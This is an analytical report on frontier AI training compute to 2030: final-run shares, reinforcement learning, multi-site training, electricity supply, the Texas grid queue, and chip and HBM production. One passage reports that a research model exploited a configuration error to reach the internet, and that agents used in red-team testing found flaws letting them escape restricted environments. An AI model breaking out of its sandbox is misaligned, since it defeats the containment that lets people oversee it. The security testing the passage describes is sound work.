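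| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Epoch estimated the FLOP behind each released model and converted them into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

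It assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the two Chinese companies, and utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining. It also compared each period's spending with models released about three months later, because developers pay for a model's training before its release.

These percentages cover all the models a company released in the period, so the largest run's share is smaller. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute, or around 9% of its R&D compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. But the percentages measure spending, and a final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a large run does, because researchers stop to fix errors and wait between jobs.

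Epoch expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. Three companies are too few to establish whether Epoch was right, but they show that OpenAI's low share in 2024 wasn't unique.

### A worked example from OpenAI's capacity

OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 40% utilization, they would deliver

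1.74 million × 2.5e22 ≈ 4.3e28 FLOP

The middle case below uses OpenAI's shares, rounded, and treats all its spending on final runs as spending on one run. The low case halves that spending to allow for other models. The high case combines Anthropic's R&D share with MiniMax's share for final runs.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D share of compute | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Largest run's share of R&D | 5% | 10% | 23% |
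| Share of the year's compute | 2.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Largest run | 1.1e27 FLOP | 2.2e27 FLOP | 6.6e27 FLOP |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 54x | 110x | 330x |
| Multiple of Grok 4 | 2x | 4x | 13x |
| Share of OpenAI's chips, if the run takes 90 days | 10% | 20% | 62% |
| Share of the world's operating chips for those 90 days | 1.1–1.5% | 2.2–2.9% | 7–9% |

A run that takes 5% of a year's compute uses 20% of the chips if it lasts 90 days, because 90 days is about a quarter of a year. If it lasted 180 days, it would use 10% of the chips and perform the same number of FLOP. Lengthening a run increases its total FLOP only if the developer also gives it a larger share of the year's compute.

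If OpenAI's fleet tripled steadily during 2026, as the company's spending plans suggest, its average size for the year would be about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. The middle case then gives a training run of about 4e27 FLOP. A run would also be that size at the end of 2026 if training compute had kept growing 4x a year since Grok 4, so keeping up with the long-run trend doesn't yet require an unusual allocation of the fleet.

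Two known runs give a rough test of these fractions. Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours. xAI had 0.20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which would provide about 1.8 billion H100-hours in a year, so the run took around 14% of a year's compute, near the high case. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000 H100s, although it had built a cluster of 100,000 to train frontier models. Those 32,000 were about 13% of the compute its AI lab had at the end of 2024, which falls between the low and middle cases. The range from low to high is wide, but developers do seem to be spread across it.

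In the 2024 report's allocation, one company had 33% of AI capacity and used 80% of that for one run, or about 26% of the total. In the middle case here, a company has 10% to 15% and uses 20% of that for one run. The company's share is lower by a factor of about 2.6, and the run's share by a factor of 4. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2024 report applied its 26% to AI capacity in the United States, and OpenAI's share of American capacity must be higher than its share of the world's. Still, even the high case uses only about a third of that 26%.

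A developer could put a larger share of its chips into one run than it has in the past, though. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could physically have put 80% of its chips into one run for 90 days and completed about 8.6e27 FLOP, but almost no one else at the company could have run an experiment until the run ended in spring.

### How the shares may move by 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's compute and will probably continue to. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May 2026 put each company at 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI's share would be 12% to 16% if its compute triples in 2026 and 16% to 21% if it quadruples, assuming the world's operating stock of compute grows 2.7x that year.

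If OpenAI's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world total, its share will reach the 33% assumed in 2024 in about three to four years, by around 2029. The assumption was far too high for 2025 but could be about right for 2030. After that, the leading developers have little room to increase their share, so their compute can soon grow only as fast as the world total.

A developer's share can also fall. SpaceXAI had the largest data center of late 2026, but SpaceX rents part of its capacity to competitors. SpaceX told investors in its S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while selling Anthropic capacity there and at Colossus 1. A separate deal gives Google 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Renting moves compute between developers without changing the world total, and Anthropic gained roughly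 what SpaceXAI gave up.

Demand from customers pulls chips away from training. At OpenAI, the share of compute going to R&D fell from about 74% in 2024 to about half in 2025. At Anthropic, it rose from at least 52% in the first half of 2025 to at least 66% a year later, even though revenue grew 14-fold. This was possible because Anthropic got much more revenue from each unit of compute.

R&D may not keep that share of compute. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that customer demand exceeds its available compute. The company secured $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity in the September quarter. Anthropic also runs its chips as one pool and assigns them where they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It can therefore move chips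 from research to customers quickly, and unmet demand gives it a strong reason to. If a developer cut R&D from half of its compute to a quarter, its largest training run would be half as large unless it cut back on experiments.

Of the three, the final run's share of R&D is the easiest for a developer to raise, because the developer only has to decide to do it. Epoch AI noted in its analysis of GPT-5 that companies kept building data centers while training runs grew more slowly, so they have more compute available relative to the size of a run. A developer that found a good use for a very large run could make up for several years of slow growth at once.

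These fractions determine how many chips the world would need for the best-known projection. A 90-day run of 2e29 FLOP takes about 32 million H100-equivalents:

| Largest run's share of the world's operating chips | World stock needed |
|---|---|
| 1.3% (low) | 2.5 billion |
| 2.5% (middle) | 1.3 billion |
| 8% (high) | 400 million |
| 26% (2024 assumption) | 120 million |

If the stock keeps growing 2.5x a year, chip makers will have sold about 2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 billion will be running, just enough for a run of 2e29 FLOP at the middle share. If additions stay flat after 2026, the total will be about 187 million, and the same run will be possible only if one developer allocates its chips almost as the 2024 report assumed. In the high case, a company has 33% of the world's chips and puts 62% of them into the run, which uses about 20% of the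 world's stock. A share of 26% is possible, but only with both a much more concentrated industry and a developer willing to set most other work aside.

OpenAI's own plan leads to a similar conclusion. At 30 GW, the run would need 22% of the company's chips, which is close to the middle case, so OpenAI could manage it without much change in how it allocates chips. At 10 GW, the run would need 66%, slightly above the high case.

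### Reinforcement learning

Training and inference have become harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though it happens as part of a training run.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains on every token it generates, generation is a quarter of the total compute. If it trains on only one token in ten, generation takes 20 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, or 77% of the total.

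Generation also uses chips less efficiently, because the model has to produce its tokens one after another. In its study of final runs, Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, and its appendix gives a lower range of 1% to 10%. Even when the developer keeps every token, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP, and it takes half of the chips' time if it runs at 10% utilization and the rest of training runs at 30%.

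A projection that converts chips into FLOP at 40% utilization can overstate a run's training compute if some of the work runs at lower utilization. If half of the run's chip time went to work at 10%, average utilization would drop to 25% and the run would deliver 37% fewer FLOP. The model might be just as good or better, but its recorded training compute would be lower even if the developer had used just as many chips.

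With reinforcement learning, chips that serve customers during the day could also generate training attempts at night, since the work is much the same. An outside analyst who divides the fleet into training and inference chips would then undercount the compute available for training.

### Spreading one run over several sites

The calculation so far assumes that a developer can use all its chips in the same run. This assumption hardly matters for runs of the size in the example, because the middle case needs about 350,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days and the high case about 1.1 million, and Colossus 2 alone has nearly 1.5 million. But a 90-day run of 2e29 FLOP needs about seven times as many chips as the largest site now under construction will have.

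In the usual method of distributed training, each site holds a full copy of the model, processes a different part of every batch, and computes a correction for each parameter. The sites have to average their corrections before the next batch starts so that the copies stay identical.

Take two sites that together have a million H100-equivalents and train a model with one trillion parameters:

1. A batch of 60 million tokens takes 6 × 1e12 × 6e7 = 3.6e20 FLOP.
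2. At 40% utilization the chips perform 7.9e20 FLOP/s, so the batch takes about 0.45 seconds.
3. With 16 bits for each correction, each site has to send 16 trillion bits.
4. Sending them within 0.45 seconds takes a connection of about 35 terabits per second in each direction.

The required bandwidth doesn't depend on the size of the model, because doubling the number of parameters doubles both the data sent per batch and the time each batch takes. Adding chips raises the required bandwidth because batches finish sooner. Using larger batches lowers it, though beyond some size the model learns little more from a larger batch.

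Delay is a smaller problem. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, so a round trip over that distance adds about 2% to a batch that takes 0.45 seconds. On the 11,000-kilometer loop in Epoch's 2024 report, averaging the corrections takes two trips around the loop, or 0.11 seconds. If the chips sat idle that whole time, the run would be about 20% slower, but developers can avoid some of this idle time by sending finished corrections while the chips work on the rest.

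Developers can also make the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches before the sites combine their results. In the researchers' test with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. The same reduction would cut the 35 terabits per second to 70 gigabits per second. The largest model in the test had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1-405B, so this is only weak evidence that the method would work for a frontier run.

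Frontier developers have already trained single models across several sites. Google's technical report on Gemini describes training Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model of about 5e25 FLOP, across multiple data centers that exchanged corrections after every batch. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pretrained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at once. The public examples of training over much longer distances are far smaller. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6e22 FLOP, about one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

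Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. A site that only generates attempts sends back text, which takes little bandwidth. It also needs a fresh copy of the model from time to time. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes 16 seconds to send over a one-terabit-per-second connection. As generation takes up more of a run, a developer can use more of its distant chips without building exceptional networks.

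Joining record-size sites may add less compute than it seems, because one company rarely has many of them. Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion, plus QTS Cedar Rapids if Meta is its user, would have about 7.2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. In 100 days at 30% utilization, they could deliver 3.7e28 FLOP, which is 1,800 times GPT-4's training compute and 1.7 times what Hyperion could deliver alone. Linking the many smaller sites that make up most of a big developer's fleet would add more.

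### Capacity that developers choose not to use

A developer may also decide not to train even when it has the chips, the power and the network. In September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its security.

That pause has ended. OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1 (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It announced this on October 23 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

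Eleven days is 3% of a year, and would make a 90-day run about 12% longer. If half of OpenAI's fleet, at its size at the end of 2025, had stood idle for that time, OpenAI would have lost about 6.5e26 FLOP, somewhat more than the whole Grok 4 run used. The real loss could have been larger, because the fleet had grown, or smaller, because OpenAI could have given the chips other work. The lost time hardly affects a projection for 2030, because when training compute grows 2.5x a year, starting a run 11 days later is equivalent to making it less than 3% smaller.

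Longer or repeated pauses would matter more, and the September pause gives some reason to expect them. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed. The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and, as of October 22, hadn't verified the company's repairs. A developer that lost three months of training in a year would have a quarter less compute for its runs, about the same effect as a fall in utilization from 40% to 30%.

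## Checking the projection against electricity supply

A 90-day run of 2e29 FLOP takes about 32 million H100-equivalents running at once. In late 2026, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. If that number keeps rising 1.4x a year, a gigawatt of new chips will run about 4.6 million at the end of 2030, and the whole run will need about 7 GW. With chips a year older, it will need about 10 GW. A leading developer can probably get that much across several sites, because it can pay far more for electricity than most other customers. But the world may not have enough power by 2030 to keep adding chips at the recent rate, which would leave fewer chips for any one run.

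### The forecast of 4 to 16 gigawatts

The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. It comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organization for the electricity industry, wrote with Epoch AI. They derived the growth in power from three other growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

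EPRI and Epoch assumed that compute grows 4.2x a year, run length 1.1x to 1.2x, and efficiency 1.33x to 1.52x. The higher efficiency figure includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. With the middle values, power grows

4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42) ≈ 2.6x a year

A simulation over the full ranges gave annual growth of 2.2x to 2.9x (10th to 90th percentile). The largest training runs drew about 100 MW in early 2025, so after a little under five years they would draw 4 GW at the lower rate and 16 GW at the higher rate.

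Most of the forecast range is above the 2.2x annual growth since 2018, because EPRI and Epoch AI expected training runs to lengthen more slowly while compute kept growing at the old rate. They acknowledged that developers might accept slower growth in compute instead. Epoch AI also cautioned that the study didn't model supply limits in detail and that so much growth might not be feasible, especially at the upper end. The range therefore describes how much power developers will want if the compute trend continues, and isn't evidence that they will get it.

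*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in 2030, assuming that the power requirement doubles every year. That is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and the paper expects severe problems with permits and equipment if a developer tries to use it all at one site. It considers 2 GW in 2028 likely to be feasible, which is consistent with the 1.6 GW of IT power now planned for Hyperion that year.

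### Energy over a year and power at one moment

Electricity forecasts usually give energy per year in terawatt-hours (TWh), while developers announce data center capacity in gigawatts (GW), which measure the rate of energy use. A data center that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh, so dividing annual energy in TWh by 8.76 gives average power in GW. The table does this for the International Energy Agency's (IEA) estimates for all the world's data centers.

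| Year | Energy used | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW |
| 2030, as projected in April 2025 | 945 TWh | 108 GW |
| 2030, as projected in November 2026 | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW |

The 2025 figure comes from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The newest projection comes from Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), which summarizes the IEA's latest World Energy Outlook. The projection has barely changed in a year and a half, even though technology companies have sharply raised their spending plans.

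According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the same outlook counts 120 GW of data center capacity worldwide and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. Data centers use about half of their installed capacity on average, partly because owners fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Grid operators must still be able to supply the peak.

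A 10 GW training run that lasts 90 days uses about 22 TWh. This is roughly 2% of what the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030, so the energy isn't hard to find, but it is difficult to get 10 GW to a small number of places at the same time.

### Why power takes longer than data centers

Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). That is about 100 times the 120 GW that the IEA expects data centers to add by 2030, though much of the new capacity will be solar, which on average produces far less than its rated capacity.

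Getting that electricity to a data center takes longer than building the data center. The IEA's 2026 waiting times are two to three years for electrical transformers and five years for gas turbines, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp. In 2025, the IEA found that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The last column of the table below applies these times to a project that starts in December 2026.

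| What someone has to build or deliver | Time | Ready by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
| Solar or wind farm | 1–5 years | 2027–2031 |
| Transformer | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years | 2031 |
| Transmission line | 4–8 years | 2030–2034 |

A developer that orders a gas turbine now will probably receive it too late for a training run in 2030. The power for that run has to come from turbines already on order, renewables, or spare capacity on existing grids. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, so some of the equipment is coming, but data centers are competing for it with utilities and other industries.

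Waits for a grid connection are longest where data centers are already concentrated. Data centers use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI estimates that their share could reach 41% to 59% by 2030. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centers would need far more power than the local grid can now supply at its peak. Britain's 140 proposed data centers could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large customers are waiting for a connection. Most of the proposed data centers in these queues will never be built, as the case of Texas shows.

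### What the Texas queue measures

By August 2026, companies had asked to connect more than 474 GW of new demand to the grid run by ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas. About 90% of the projects were data centers. The highest demand ERCOT had ever met was a little over 90 GW. The requests totaled nearly four times the capacity of all the world's data centers.

Developers file many requests because a request costs little compared with a data center. A developer that wants one site can file for several, wait to see which gets power first, and abandon the rest. Utilities can't easily detect this because the rules for large customers have required less disclosure than those for power plants, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Most projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million per gigawatt, by July 2026 to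 enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

The data center itself costs several hundred times as much. The IEA expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centers by 2030, and dividing this by 120 GW of new capacity gives about $33 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. At that rate, building everything in the Texas queue would cost about $16 trillion, four times the IEA's forecast for worldwide investment by 2030.

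ERCOT's own sorting of the projects in September, reported in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, gives a better idea of how many are serious.

| Result of the sorting | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

Only 13% of the power went into the top tier, and that placement was conditional. Even 66 GW probably overstates what companies will build, since it is more than half of what the IEA expects data centers to add worldwide by 2030. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." In March 2026, large customers had approval to switch on 9.0 GW and were using only 3.9 GW, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an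 unofficial compilation of ERCOT's slides.

The queue still matters for planning, because ERCOT can't tell which transmission lines to build until it knows which customers will go ahead with their projects. In April its preliminary forecast had demand peaking at 368 GW in 2032, mostly because of large new customers. In Batch Zero, ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more together so that it can allocate the available capacity and identify the lines it needs. The plan for those lines is due in fall 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), and construction comes after that.

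### The Texas pause and local limits

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the grid. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving large data centers to start drawing power. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt the permits that data centers need. The agency resumed issuing permits by November 16, two weeks after the midterm elections, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due by December 10, and the utility commission plans to discuss them on December 17.

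The pause has little effect on capacity due in the next year or two. It exempts sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate all their own power, and the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). It has delayed later projects by about four months so far. At growth of 2.5x a year, a four-month delay lowers the affected compute on a given date by 26%. If a fifth of the world's new capacity were in the affected queue, probably an overestimate, the world total would fall by about 5%.

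The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, at the center of the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Because data centers take two years or more to build, the pause affects capacity from about 2029. Local opposition can therefore lead developers to move or delay projects without yet having much effect on the number of chips running.

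### Ways around the grid

Developers that can't wait for a full grid connection have four main options, and most large sites combine several of them.

**Gas generation on site.** xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, and in 2025 it ran part of the site on gas generators while it waited for the local utility to raise its supply to 300 MW. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 GW of such projects planned for US data centers, but satellite images showed that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its November outlook lists about 180 GW of planned or in-progress projects to give US data centers their own power supply. That total reflects developers' interest in avoiding the grid and may include projects that don't have turbines.

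The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand to cover breakdowns, maintenance and sudden changes in load. A 1 GW data center therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Epoch's 2024 estimate of $6,000 per H100 for building and running a gas plant comes to about $3.5 billion per gigawatt. If that estimate included no spare generators, 70% more capacity would raise it to at most $6 billion, because spare generators burn little extra fuel.

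**Batteries.** Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop work together, so their power demand can jump faster than a generator can respond. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* cites an IEA example in which a block of AI servers went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Batteries smooth these jumps, and larger ones can power a site for the few hours when the grid is short of electricity. Colossus 1 uses Tesla batteries, and the IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of storage by 2030. At an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, a battery that can run a 1 GW site for four hours costs $800 million. The site still needs a source of electricity to charge it.

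**Nuclear contracts.** Amazon avoided the wait for construction by contracting for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant already running in Pennsylvania. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, the full 960 MW would cost about $840 million a year. The contract adds no electricity to the region, though, so someone eventually has to replace what other customers used to get from the plant. Microsoft's agreement to buy power from Three Mile Island does add electricity, because the owner is restarting a closed reactor there. Conditional agreements for small modular reactors rose from 25 to 45 GW, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, but datacenters are unlikely to get much of that by 2030.

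Grid operators size their networks for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that agrees to use less in those hours can connect without waiting for new lines. The new Texas rules include a route for customers that accept such cuts. EPRI has started trials of flexible data centers in Lenoir, North Carolina, in Phoenix and in Paris.

Temporarily switching off the datacenter may be the cheapest option. A gigawatt of H100s rented out at $2 an hour each brings in about $12 billion a year, so switching off the entire site for 100 hours costs about $140 million. If all 100 hours fell within a 90-day training run, the run would take about four days longer.

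### Does power limit the buildout, or only make it dearer?

Epoch's 2024 report found that power was the constraint most likely to limit a training run in 2030, and a Tom's Hardware article on the IEA's outlook describes the grid as the real bottleneck. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and others counter that electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, so developers can pay whatever it takes to get more.

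The cost figures support Patel. If a gigawatt of data center costs $33 billion and lasts five years, it costs $6.7 billion a year before interest. We assume the site runs at full power all year, and the electricity prices are illustrative.

| Electricity price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Share of total cost | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.44 billion | 6% | – |
| $100 | $0.88 billion | 12% | 6% |
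| $200 | $1.75 billion | 21% | 18% |

The result is similar for Grok 4. Its training run used about 310 GWh of electricity, which would cost $31 million at $100 per MWh. That is 6% of the $490 million that renting the chips would have cost.

Waiting for grid power costs a developer much more than buying expensive electricity. A developer that runs a gigawatt for a year on electricity at $200 per megawatt-hour, instead of waiting a year for grid electricity at $50, pays about $1.3 billion extra. In that year the site brings in $12 billion of rental income, or about $5 billion after the cost of the data center and electricity at $50. A developer with enough customers should therefore accept very high electricity prices, provided it can buy the equipment.

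That condition is the weak point of the argument. If every developer offers more for the same turbines, the price rises and the richest buyers get them first, but factories still need years to make more. Higher prices bring some extra power sooner, for example from small engines or adapted jet engines, but these are also running short, and turbine blades are especially scarce. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for a single leading developer, which can outbid others, and weaker for the world total.

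Power hasn't stopped the largest projects so far. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centers whose estimated capacity rose about tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026. They should reach about 50 GW when complete. The agency expects bottlenecks in advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment to slow the industry. If chips run short first, developers may never reach the limit on power.

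### How many chips the expected supply could run

The IEA's outlook includes about 90 GW of new AI capacity by the end of the decade. OpenAI's plan for 30 GW would take nearly a third of it. If efficiency improves 1.4x a year and companies add the same amount of power each year, each gigawatt added from 2027 to 2030 should power about 2.5 million H100-equivalents on average. The new capacity could then power about 225 million. Adding the 53 million sold by the end of 2026 gives a world stock of roughly 280 million, about five times today's.

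The next table shows the largest 90-day run that such a stock would support. The first two shares are the middle and high cases from the previous section, and the last is the share Epoch assumed in 2024.

| Share of the world's chips in one run | H100-equivalents | Largest run | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7 million | 4.3e28 FLOP | 2,200x | 87x |
| 8% | 22 million | 1.4e29 FLOP | 6,900x | 280x |
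| 11% | 32 million | 2e29 FLOP | 10,000x | 400x |
| 26% | 73 million | 4.5e29 FLOP | 23,000x | 900x |

If the stock instead kept growing 2.5x a year, 1.3 to 1.6 billion H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2030. They would need at least 280 GW even if all were as efficient as the newest chips. That is more than the 240 GW the IEA expects for all data centers, including those that don't run AI. Either the growth in chips slows well before 2030, or the IEA's forecast is much too low.

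The IEA's forecast may be too low. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025, but the stock of AI chips tripled that year, and its power demand should have roughly doubled even after efficiency gains. Some of those chips had not yet been installed, which explains part of the gap. Morgan Stanley expects five companies alone to add about 90 GW by 2028. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) raised its scenarios for American data centers by 60%, and now projects that they will use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5%. If national consumption stays near 4,000 TWh, the top of that range is an average of 78 GW, over two-thirds of what the IEA expects for the whole world.

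If companies added 180 GW of AI capacity, twice what the IEA expects, the stock would reach about 500 million H100-equivalents. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need a little over 6% of them, which is more than twice the middle share but below the high one.

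## Checking the projection against chip and memory production

The IEA's power forecast leaves room for about 225 million new H100-equivalents from 2027 through 2030, an average of 56 million a year, compared with roughly 33 million in 2026. Chip makers can probably manage this, because AI uses only about a ninth of the world's most advanced silicon wafers and AI chip designers can outbid phone and computer makers for more. Keeping up growth of 2.5x a year until 2030 would be much harder, because it would take more than twice as many advanced wafers in 2030 as the whole industry made in 2025.

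### From wafer to finished chip

Making an AI chip takes three main steps:

1. A chip factory prints circuits onto a 12-inch disc of silicon called a wafer. The most advanced processes have names such as 5 nm and 3 nm, where a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Each wafer yields dozens of usable logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.
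2. A memory maker stacks memory dies on top of one another to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the logic dies with data.
3. A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that contains dense wiring. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. Packaging starts about eight weeks before a finished chip ships, and a packaging failure can ruin both the logic and the memory. A designer that runs short of one part can't use the others, so the scarcest part determines how many chips it can make.

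| Part | Main suppliers | How fast supply can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic (3–5 nm) | TSMC, with about 90% | 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4–5 years to build one |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Probably about 2 years for new production lines |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with nearly all of it | Capacity nearly doubled during 2025 |

The lead times for logic chips come from Epoch's estimates. The lead time for memory is a guess based on how long it takes to upgrade a chip factory.

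### Where supply was tight in 2025

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic, according to Epoch AI. For each part, Epoch calculated

share = chips made × amount of the part per chip ÷ world supply

It took the number of chips from its sales estimates and added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It also moved each supply figure back by 8 to 16 weeks, because factories use the parts well before they ship the chip.

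| Part | Basis for world supply | Supply for chips made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | TSMC's revenue, wafer prices and market share | 3.2–3.5 million wafers |
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the market's size | $31.6 billion |
| Packaging | Analysts' reports of TSMC's monthly capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers |

The logic calculation starts with TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers, which was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% share gives a world total of 445,000. Epoch AI compared its TSMC figure with SemiAnalysis's, which was 385,000. The chip counts are less certain because companies don't publish sales of each model, and the die sizes and failure rates are partly estimated.

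Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) revised the results slightly. It put the four designers' share of logic at about 11% and their share of packaging at 80% to 85% after TSMC expanded. The designers still used nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025.

AI's high share of HBM and advanced packaging doesn't by itself prove a shortage. Manufacturers make both almost exclusively for AI chips, so AI would use most of the supply even if there were plenty. Better evidence is that all three HBM makers were effectively sold out by May 2026, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

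The shortage grew even though US export controls had largely ended HBM sales to China, which freed up supply for American designers. They used the extra supply for chips with more memory, such as Nvidia's B300, which has 288 GB, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

### Counting the chips

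Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The 2e29 FLOP run, which would take 90 days on 32 million H100-equivalents, would take 146 days on 20 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a lower total in January 2026, but Epoch AI then had Nvidia's revenue only through October 2025.

The projection to 2030 starts from the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, including 33 million sold that year. Nvidia's output provides a rough check on the 33 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, so total sales would be up to 38 million. But Epoch AI's conversion multiplies each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on, which makes a B300 worth about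 3.4 H100s instead of the 2.5 it is worth by 8-bit speed. Correcting for this lowers Nvidia's output to perhaps 18 million and the world total to about 30 million, so 33 million is reasonable.

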